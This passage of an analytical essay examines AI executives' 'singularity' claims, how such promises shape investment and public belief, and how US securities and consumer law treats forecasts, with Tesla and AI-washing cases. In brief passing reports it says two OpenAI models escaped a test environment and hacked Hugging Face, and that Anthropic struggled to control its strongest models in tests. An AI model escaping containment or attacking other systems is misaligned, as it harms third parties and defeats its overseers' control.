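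These people meant different things by "singularity". The writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea in 1993, meant that machines more intelligent than people would create still more intelligent ones, until "our models must be discarded". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself. Clark meant scientific progress so fast that people struggle to keep up. The Collisons meant something much more modest. In the August letter, Stripe (2026) called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and said it had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies.

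Only Stripe among them offered much business data. According to Kahn, the number of companies using Atlas, Stripe's service for incorporating in Delaware, more than doubled from January. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 percent in a year, its biggest increase ever, and the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage. Stripe also told investors that its own net revenue rose 41 percent in the first half of the year.

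Some of this growth probably reflects Stripe's popularity rather than a change in the economy. Kahn cites an analysis of US Census Bureau data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20 percent since 2025, while larger firms were forming at roughly the same rate as before. The two sets of figures don't cover the same businesses, but the national increase is much smaller than Stripe's. AI companies are also unusually likely to use Stripe, and the letter acknowledges that innovative businesses tend to choose it.

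The improvement also began before 1 January. Stripe had described the companies that joined in 2025 as its "highest performing yet", and the payments it handled grew 34 percent that year. The data are decent evidence that AI is making it easier to start a small company, but a rapid increase in the number of small companies is a much smaller change than anything Vinge described.

The letter also contains a gap claim. Stripe handles payments worth almost 2 percent of global GDP, a figure it called "microscopic relative to what could be possible". It asked investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about nine times today's. It said the world would be 80 percent of the way there if everyone produced as much as the Irish do, around $100,000 per person. The arithmetic is right, but Ireland is a poor benchmark because its GDP includes the profits of many foreign companies based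 there for tax reasons.

Clark's evidence was mostly about science. In his lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he cited AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He argued that research had been getting less productive for half a century and that AI could reverse this. Mathematics is a good example of what he means by the singularity, since mathematicians may need months or years to understand the results OpenAI posted in October. It is not yet clear that biology or engineering is moving nearly as fast.

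He also gave an economic forecast. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's internal model projects US GDP rising from a little over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 if the technology keeps improving. The headline attributes the whole increase of nearly 50 percent to AI. But if the figures include inflation, GDP would reach about $37 trillion anyway by growing 5 percent a year, which is about the recent rate. In that case, AI would account for only about half of the increase.

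These claims also became stronger as the press repeated them. The Collisons wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", which describes a planning assumption. In Kahn's article, this became "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", which is a claim about the world. Clark's published text defines the singularity as progress that is hard for people to keep up with, while 财联社 defined it as AI developing beyond human control. Clark improvised parts of the lecture, so he may have said something closer to 财联社's definition.

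### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist, suggested how claims like these could matter even if few people fully believe them. In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, he described a cycle that starts when somebody promises that a new technology will do something valuable. If enough people take the promise seriously, it attracts money and researchers, who turn it into specific targets. Other people then plan around the targets, and the promise becomes a requirement that a company or laboratory can't safely ignore.

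Moore's law is a common example of a forecast that came true partly because so many companies planned for it. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, first made the prediction in 1965. By the 1990s the industry was publishing roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need. Equipment makers built machines for chips that nobody could make yet, because they expected chipmakers to buy them, and each chipmaker kept to the schedule because it expected its rivals to.

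Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed this kind of research in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They argued that expectations help create the future they describe by attracting investment, giving people roles and making them feel obliged to deliver. They also discussed evidence that people at some distance from a piece of research are often more certain about it than the researchers, who see more of what could go wrong. This would explain why a phone company's chief executive made a prediction with fewer caveats than the head of an AI company did.

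Stripe seems to be planning in the way van Lente described. It told investors that it had been "operating on that basis" since January, and it is building payment tools for AI agents that may one day buy things on their own. In the same letter, Stripe announced its largest acquisition, OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, put the price at more than $8 billion. Schulman similarly said that Verizon, with more than 250,000 employees and contractors, would have to replace "very defined roles and functions" with a more fluid organisation. If enough companies make changes like these, AI developers will have more customers and more money for research, which will make the forecasts more likely to come true.

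But a promise can attract a lot of money and still disappoint, as Zuckerberg's metaverse has so far. The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight. Chipmakers had commercial reasons to improve their chips regardless of Moore's forecast, and nobody can test what would have happened in the 1970s without it. The theory explains how a claim could change what companies do, but showing whether claims change what people believe takes an experiment.

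### Does an earlier date worry people more?

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran such an experiment on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They tested whether believing that AI would replace workers soon would make people worry more about losing their jobs and want the government to do more about it.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups read a short text saying that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics that could replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The date given for this was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were, how worried they were about losing their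 job, and whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than people who read nothing, but their views on policy were no different. People who read a forecast also expected automation slightly sooner, according to UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

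The press release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. This contradicts the abstract and a later passage in the release, which says that of the three dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss. The ScienceBlog article *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 group was more worried than the 2026 group about losing jobs within the next decade.

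This result is strange, because a forecast for 2060 has little bearing on the next ten years. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the later date more believable. Or the date may hardly have mattered, and reading about AI replacing nurses and teachers may have been enough to make people a bit more worried. The difference between the dates could also be chance. If the groups were the same size, each had 610 people, and two groups of that size can easily differ by five percentage points by chance on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. For the same reason, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the earlier dates.

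Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". That fairly describes how people respond to reading one short text, but the study doesn't show how they would respond to hearing similar forecasts every week for two years, which is closer to what has happened since. Many participants, including those in the group that read nothing, had probably heard such forecasts by March 2024, so one more may have made little difference.

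The experiment also did not test whether the source of the forecast matters, since the texts attributed it to unnamed experts. People might take a forecast more seriously from the head of an AI company, who knows what the company is building, or less seriously, because that person has a product to sell. A simple extension would give everyone the same forecast and vary only the named source.

Menon and Zhang asked only about a threat, but leaders also promise cures for diseases and higher incomes. People may change their minds more readily about those benefits.

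### What the public expects and wants

Surveys show what people believe, but not where they got their beliefs. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 American adults in three waves, one in late 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023 the median forecast was that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, would arrive in five years. One in five respondents thought some AI was already sentient.

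AI leaders rarely promise that their products will have feelings, so these expectations probably have other sources, such as films and people's own conversations with chatbots. Anthis and colleagues found that people already attributed a surprising degree of mind to AI in 2021. That was a year before ChatGPT came out and about seven months before a Google engineer made news by saying the company's chatbot was sentient.

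Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed Swedish adults between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* and found that respondents expected slower progress. Of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults they invited, 1,026 replied.

| Will AI lead to this? | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| Much better living standards | 40.3% |
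| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that do every type of job as well as people | 28.4% |

People expected the medical breakthroughs within six to ten years and machines able to do every job in more than 20. More of them expected superintelligence beyond human control than expected machines that match people at every job. These answers could be consistent, because a machine could outwit everyone and still be unable to do physical work such as plumbing. But many people may also have answered according to how they felt about AI in general, without a particular sequence of events in mind.

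The Swedes' medical forecast is similar to Amodei's, but he can't have been the main reason for it, because his essay came out in October 2024 and the survey had been running since June. Amodei and the Swedes could have been responding to the same news, such as AI's success at predicting the shapes of proteins. The public can also influence leaders, if leaders learn which promises their audiences like and repeat those. Agreement between leaders and the public is therefore weak evidence that the leaders persuaded anyone. To test whether a claim persuaded people, researchers would need to measure their beliefs before and after they heard it, and compare them with similar people who never heard it.

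Leaders and the public disagree about some aspects of AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The public worried about losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while those on the list saw many benefits and talked more about regulation. Among those on the list, academics, younger people and people who were not billionaires had views closer to the public's.

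The comparison provides only limited evidence about technology leaders, because just 31 of the 100 influential people worked in industry and others were academics, artists or officials. Moreira and colleagues took the influential people's views from published interviews, in which a journalist chose the questions, while the public answered on a website the researchers designed. This difference in method may explain some of the difference between the groups.

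More recent polls show that many Americans want AI to slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

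People who think AI is developing too fast presumably agree with leaders that it is developing fast. Leaders may therefore have convinced the public that AI will be extremely powerful without convincing them that this is good. Anthis and colleagues found a similar combination in 2023, when 63 percent of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than people. If leaders' claims about future progress produced these views, they raised expectations of AI but made it less appealing. The polls can't confirm this, because people could have formed the same opinion by using the products.

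### What share prices show

Investors' expectations should be easier to measure, because a share price changes within seconds of news. Economists use event studies, which estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and subtract that expected movement from the actual movement after an announcement. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and it rises 4.2 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is 3 percent. Averaging over many announcements cancels out most of the effect of unrelated news.

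During the internet boom, a company could raise its share price sharply just by taking an internet-related name. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, examined 95 companies that did this in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares had abnormal returns of about 74 percent in the ten days around the announcement, and the effect was similar whether or not a company did much business online. Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gains faded in the following months, but their sample ended in July 1999, well before internet shares collapsed.

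Later studies found that such gains can be short-lived. In *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), Stephanie Cheng and colleagues looked at companies that announced a first move into blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. Shares of companies with vague plans and no record in the field rose over the first week, then lost most of the gain within about a month.

Announcing an AI project has not reliably raised a company's share price. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Investment on Firm Value* (2022), Ariel Lui, Maggie Lee and Eric Ngai studied 62 listed American companies that announced AI investments between 2015 and 2019. The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.77 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have doubted that the projects would repay their cost.

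After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, investors favored companies that AI might help. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang ranked companies by how much of their employees' work a language model could do. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than those in the least exposed, or roughly 4 points in total. But investors were reacting to a product they could try themselves, rather than to a chief executive's claims.

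None of these studies isolates the effect of a general claim about how much progress is still to come. The closest thing to a test involved quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers. On 7 January 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told analysts that "very useful" quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away. The next day, shares in the quantum computing companies IonQ and Rigetti fell by about 39 and 45 percent. Nothing else that day seems big enough to explain the falls, so Huang's remark was almost certainly the main cause.

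Both companies' shares were back above their earlier prices by that autumn, so the effect lasted only months. The shares were also unusually sensitive to this kind of remark because the companies had little revenue, their share prices had risen several-fold in the few months before it, and almost all of their value depended on when the technology would work. Huang was probably more believable because he runs one of the world's most valuable companies and was making a pessimistic forecast about a field that was not his main business.

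Large companies are harder to study because their leaders often make bold claims alongside other news. Meta's shares fell about 11 percent the day after Zuckerberg wrote of "the opportunity ahead" in October 2025, but Meta had also announced higher spending and a tax charge of almost $16 billion. The effect of a single remark is also rarely large enough to distinguish from ordinary price movements. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points from day to day, a statement has to move the price by about 4 percent before anyone can be fairly sure it had an effect. A study of 100 statements could detect an average effect of about 0.4 percent.

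The singularity announcements don't show whether leaders' claims change investors' expectations, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Stripe were all private companies when their leaders made them. A private company's valuation changes only when somebody buys or sells a stake. Investors valued Stripe at $159 billion in February 2026, up from $91.5 billion a year earlier, but that was six months before the letter. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Clark spoke, and according to 财联社, recent reports had put its expected valuation at around $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion. That shows only that investors can become less optimistic about a company while its founders remain very optimistic about its technology.

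### Marketing or a duty to warn?

Critics think talk of the singularity is mostly salesmanship. *The silicon god delusion* (2026), on the Financial Times blog FT Alphaville, mocked Stripe's letter for "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty" and pointed out that AI's effects on national productivity and employment were still barely visible. It also argued that the chief executive of a listed company might have had to explain what he meant. Stripe told its investors that being private was a "growing advantage" in the singularity, so the vague term was part of its case for staying private and avoiding such questions.

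Critics have also accused leaders of using warnings as marketing. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people in AI talk about regulation to distract from their plans to make money. That is possible, but excerpts from magazine interviews can't show someone's motives.

Leaders reply that keeping quiet would be irresponsible. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Clark wrote that he takes his responsibility "extremely seriously" because he both describes AI's progress and helps cause it. He told the IMF audience that AI was still under human control but that governments had only a few years to build safeguards. He also called for the strictest human oversight of biological research in which AI can design new viruses. A company that only wanted to sell AI would have little reason to ask for such oversight,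 although a company that warns that its product is dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful.

Leaders also disagree about how frightening their message should be. Altman said on a podcast that the singularity would be "hugely positive" and called some other companies' visions "quite terrifying". His remarks came out days after OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. ABC News reported the two stories together, but Altman may have recorded the podcast before the news broke, so the timing doesn't prove he was trying to distract from it.

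Whether the claims are true matters more than the motives behind them, and both sincere warnings and sales pitches can be right or wrong. But a leader who wants people to prepare should care whether warnings work, and Menon and Zhang's results suggest that giving the public an earlier date does little by itself. Clark may have chosen a better audience when he spoke to several hundred finance officials and central bankers, who can change budgets and rules without first persuading everyone else.

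## Can the law hold a company to what its leaders say about the future?

In the United States, a company that lies about what its product does now can face lawsuits, penalties and criminal charges. It rarely faces these over a forecast that proved wrong, unless someone can show that the speaker did not believe it. Vague claims like Page's one percent carry almost no legal risk. These rules have been tested more on Tesla than on most companies, because investors, customers and a state regulator have each brought a case over what it said about self-driving.

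### What an investor has to prove

Investors usually sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and a regulation called Rule 10b-5, which ban false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set out the requirements in a 2022 opinion, FindLaw's *Macomb County Employees' Retirement System v. Align Technology, Inc*. The investor must prove six things:

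1. The company made a false statement, or left something out, on a matter important to investors.
2. The speaker meant to deceive or was deliberately reckless, which lawyers call scienter.
3. The statement was connected with a purchase or sale of securities.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The false statement caused the loss.

Suppose a chief executive says that a company's robot works without human help, and an investor buys shares at $100. A newspaper then reveals that people operate the robot remotely, and the price falls to $70. If the chief executive knew the claim was false, the investor probably has a good case. If the robot works as described and the price falls because a rival makes a cheaper one, the investor has no case.

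Intent, or scienter, is often the hardest part to prove. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint must contain specific facts that make intent at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Investors generally have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents, so a case can fail for lack of evidence that only the company has.

### Vague optimism

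Puffery is a statement too vague or promotional for a reasonable investor or buyer to rely on. For example, in spring 2019 executives at Align, which makes clear dental braces, called China "a huge market opportunity" and spoke of "tremendous growth" there. In July Align revealed that its growth in China had fallen from around 70 percent to between 20 and 30 percent, and its shares dropped 27 percent in a day. The judges accepted that growth had probably slowed by the time the executives spoke. They still ruled for Align, partly because nobody could objectively verify words like "tremendous" and because investors "know how to devalue the optimism of corporate executives".

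That assumption about investors is doubtful. In the late 1990s, some companies' share prices rose after they took internet-related names, which shows that vague promises can move prices. But a court that allowed suits over the word "tremendous" would have to decide how much growth is tremendous, and it has no way to do so.

"We are at one percent of what is possible" would almost certainly count as puffery despite the number, because nobody knows the total. Vague optimism is riskier when the speaker knows things are going badly. An executive who said "business is great" the day after losing the company's only customer could not safely rely on "great" being vague.

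### The safe harbour for forecasts

The 1995 law also protects forecasts, in a section known as the safe harbour. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade, § 78u–5*, covers "forward-looking statements", which include revenue projections, plans for products and the assumptions behind them. An investor can't win a suit over such a statement if any one of these is true:

- The company identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make the result different.
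- It was not important to investors.
- The investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

Because one condition is enough, good warnings can protect a forecast even if the speaker privately disbelieves it. The Ninth Circuit has read the law that way since 2010. Someone giving a forecast aloud can say that results may differ and refer listeners to a document containing the full warnings, which is why calls with analysts often open with a disclaimer about forward-looking statements.

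According to the law firm Pillsbury, a warning is not meaningful if it presents a risk as merely possible when the company knows the risk is already occurring. For example, a company that says "we may lose our largest customer" after the customer has left gets no protection from those words.

| Statement | Can anyone check it? | Main protection | When could investors win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are at one percent of what is possible" | No | Puffery | Almost never |
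| "Our product will do this by next year" | Yes, next year | Safe harbour | The warnings were inadequate and the speaker knew it was false |
| "Our product does this now" | Yes, today | None specific to it | It was false, and the speaker knew or was deliberately reckless |

Investors would also have to prove the other requirements, such as a loss. Missing a deadline proves only that the forecast was wrong, not what the speaker believed when making it.

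Tesla benefited from the safe harbour before the disputes over self-driving. In 2017 Musk set a goal of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, and some factory staff told him it was unreasonable. Investors sued and lost. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* explains that a goal can qualify for the safe harbour even if it includes assumptions about present facts, and that disagreement inside a company does not by itself prove intent to deceive.

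### Tesla's investors

Musk missed his dates for driverless Teslas year after year, and two Oakland County employees' funds sued over what he and the company had told investors between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024. *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin that also covers the Tesla case, describes how the judge sorted the statements.

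She treated the dates as forward-looking statements within the safe harbour. "Absurdly safe" and "superhuman" were puffery, because no one could verify them objectively. She considered some of the safety claims checkable, including that safety "bears out in the statistics" and that serious injuries in a Tesla were "quite rare". The investors' challenge to these statements failed because they had not given enough facts to show that the statements were false when Musk made them. The research and crash reports they cited came from other times and did not contradict the claim that the technology was safer than ordinary driving.

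The investors appealed to the Ninth Circuit and lost again on 2 December 2025, in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The three judges found that the investors had not adequately alleged either falsity or scienter, so they did not need the safe harbour.

The judges noted that Tesla told drivers to pay full attention. They took Musk's safety claim to mean that a person using the system was safer than a person without it, not that the car was safer on its own. Musk had also called the system "capable of zero intervention drives", but had mentioned that he still had to intervene. The judges concluded that he had not claimed full autonomy. This is a fair literal reading, because a car that finishes one trip in ten without help is capable of such trips, but many listeners probably took him to mean more.

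The judges said that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion is generally misleading only if the speaker does not hold it, includes a false statement of fact in it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. The funds had not shown that Musk disbelieved his dates. Tesla had told California regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which suggests that his method was poor but not that he was lying.

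The funds also pointed out that Musk had sold a lot of shares. This did not persuade the judges, because he sold them after the bad news was public and needed the cash to buy Twitter. In January 2026 the panel refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

The decision is unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it. But it is a useful guide to how the same court might treat AI companies' forecasts, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. A chief executive who predicts AGI in two years, believes it and warns that research is uncertain would have most of the defences that worked for Musk.

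### Tesla's customers

Different rules apply when customers sue. Under California's consumer laws, the test is whether a statement would mislead a reasonable buyer, and most claims don't require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. The federal safe harbour does not apply, because it covers only securities suits.

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 in 2017 for two driver-assistance packages, one of them called Full Self-Driving. He sued over Tesla's or Musk's claims, first made in October 2016, that every new Tesla had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" and that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on both claims, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face False Advertising Claims it Misled Buyers About Self-Driving* (2024) reports.

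Her next major ruling, the Northern District of California's *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), allowed thousands of California buyers to sue together over the hardware claim. She thought the claim could be checked for all of them at once. An engineer hired by LoSavio's lawyers had testified that the sensors in every version of the hardware worked poorly in bad weather. Musk had said in 2024 that Tesla would have to replace the computers of some customers who had bought the package.

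Tesla replied that it had warned on its website that self-driving depended on "validation and regulatory approval". Lin answered that a buyer could believe this and still believe the car had the right hardware. The warning may have made things worse by leading customers to blame regulators for a delay when Tesla had never applied for the approval it would need in California.

The hardware claim is partly about the future, because nobody could be sure the cameras and computer were sufficient until someone wrote software that worked on them. But Tesla stated it as a fact about the cars on sale, which made it much easier to challenge than a prediction.

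The promise of a cross-country drive was the most specific forecast in the case, and it had failed. But Lin refused to let buyers sue over it as a group, because too few could have seen it. Musk had made the claim only four times, and one of his tweets about it drew around 300 responses.

The hardware claim later ran into the same problem. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out Lin's order, finding that the buyers could not show they had all seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. If they fail, most will probably get nothing, since few people will pay for a long lawsuit over a few thousand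 dollars.

### The California regulator

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, had an easier task because it did not have to find buyers who had seen an advertisement or lost money. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading the public with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a sentence on its website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

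Tesla's lawyers argued that "capability" in the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The administrative law judge rejected this argument. She found that a reasonable buyer would think the car could travel safely without constant human attention, and that this belief was wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", as the Daily Dot quotes her. She wrote that Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek (2026)).

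She proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department accepted her findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The department put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

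### AI washing

Federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, have brought several cases over AI washing, which means exaggerating a company's AI capabilities to investors or customers.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the abilities it described | $225,000 penalty (2024) |
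| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty (2024) |
| Kubient, an advertising company | It had earned $1.3 million by testing its AI on customers' data | The tests never happened, and its chief executive faked the reports | A year and a day in prison for the chief executive (2025) |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | SEC order without a fine (2025) |
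| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases | Contractors, many in the Philippines, did it by hand | Fraud charges against the founder (2025) |

The two advisers settled without admitting or denying the findings, and their penalties were small. Some other cases involved much more money from investors. Kubient raised $33 million using documents that praised its AI and included the false revenue, Goodwin reports, and prosecutors said Nate had raised more than $40 million.

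All five claims were about the present or the past. An investigator could compare each one with what the software did at the time, for example by counting how many orders Presto's system handled without human help. If Nate's founder had told investors that people were completing the purchases but that AI would take over within two years, prosecutors would have had to show that he did not believe that prediction.

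This pattern probably exists because false claims about existing products are easier to prove than dishonest forecasts. The safe harbour does not explain it, because it applies only to private suits and the SEC can still pursue dishonest forecasts. The lack of similar cases over predictions of AGI is therefore not evidence that those predictions were honest or careful.

### When plaintiffs want the forecast to be true

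On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). As evidence, they cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and the companies' own acknowledgements that the technology might someday destroy humanity.

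Unlike Tesla's investors, who had to argue that Musk's forecasts were false, the nonprofits in this suit want the court to take AI leaders' warnings seriously. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, and years of public warnings make it hard for these companies to claim that nobody foresaw the danger. They could reply that the warnings were opinions about an uncertain future, which is a reasonable legal defence but an awkward one for a leader who has asked governments to act on the same warnings.

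But the warnings do not settle the case. The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they list five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. A practice generally counts as unlawful only if it breaks some other law, and believing that a product is dangerous does not by itself break one.

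The plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property. California's highest court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice it is suing over. Even so, halting an industry would be an extraordinary order for a trial judge under a law that people mostly use against misleading advertisements and unfair fees. When Bot Mutiny reported on the suit the next day, none of the companies had responded and no court had ruled.

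### Anthropic's filing and its leaders' essays

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public adds another way for the law to hold the company to what its leaders say. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must describe the main risks of buying them. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an important false statement in the final version of the filing without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour. Courts still give some protection to forecasts with specific warnings, under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", so a company has good reason to list the risks thoroughly.

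Dario Amodei's essays are about what AI might do to the world, while the risk factors in a company's filing are about what might happen to its shareholders. *Machines of Loving Grace* covers AI's benefits, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, covers its dangers, including AI that acts against people's wishes and people who use it to build weapons. In a filing, the same disaster matters because it could lead to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Shareholders could also lose money if AI cured many diseases, as Amodei hoped in the first essay, but Anthropic earned too little to pay for its non-cancelable computing contracts.

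This makes risk factors poor evidence of what a company's leaders expect. Lawyers include a risk because leaving it out could be expensive, even if no one at the company thinks it likely. The essays are probably a better guide to Amodei's own beliefs, although he also had reasons to make AI sound important.

The essays could still matter in court if the filing were more reassuring than the essays. An investor could then quote Amodei's warnings to show that Anthropic knew about a danger it had played down. The rule about risks that are already occurring could matter too, because Axios reported in November that Anthropic had struggled to control its strongest models in internal tests. If the report is accurate, a warning that such problems "could" arise would protect the company less than a description of the problems it has already had.

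A founder's remarks to the press can become part of a company's stock offering. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Page and Brin days before Google's shares began trading, a period when the law restricts what a company may say outside its official documents. Google added the whole interview to its filing, which made the company legally responsible for what its founders had told the magazine.

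A company's leaders have more legal protection when they talk about its future once it has listed its shares. The safe harbour for forecasts covers only companies that already file regular public reports, so it didn't protect Amodei's forecasts about Anthropic's business when he wrote his essays. It would protect forecasts he made after a listing, provided that Anthropic published suitable warnings or he believed what he said.
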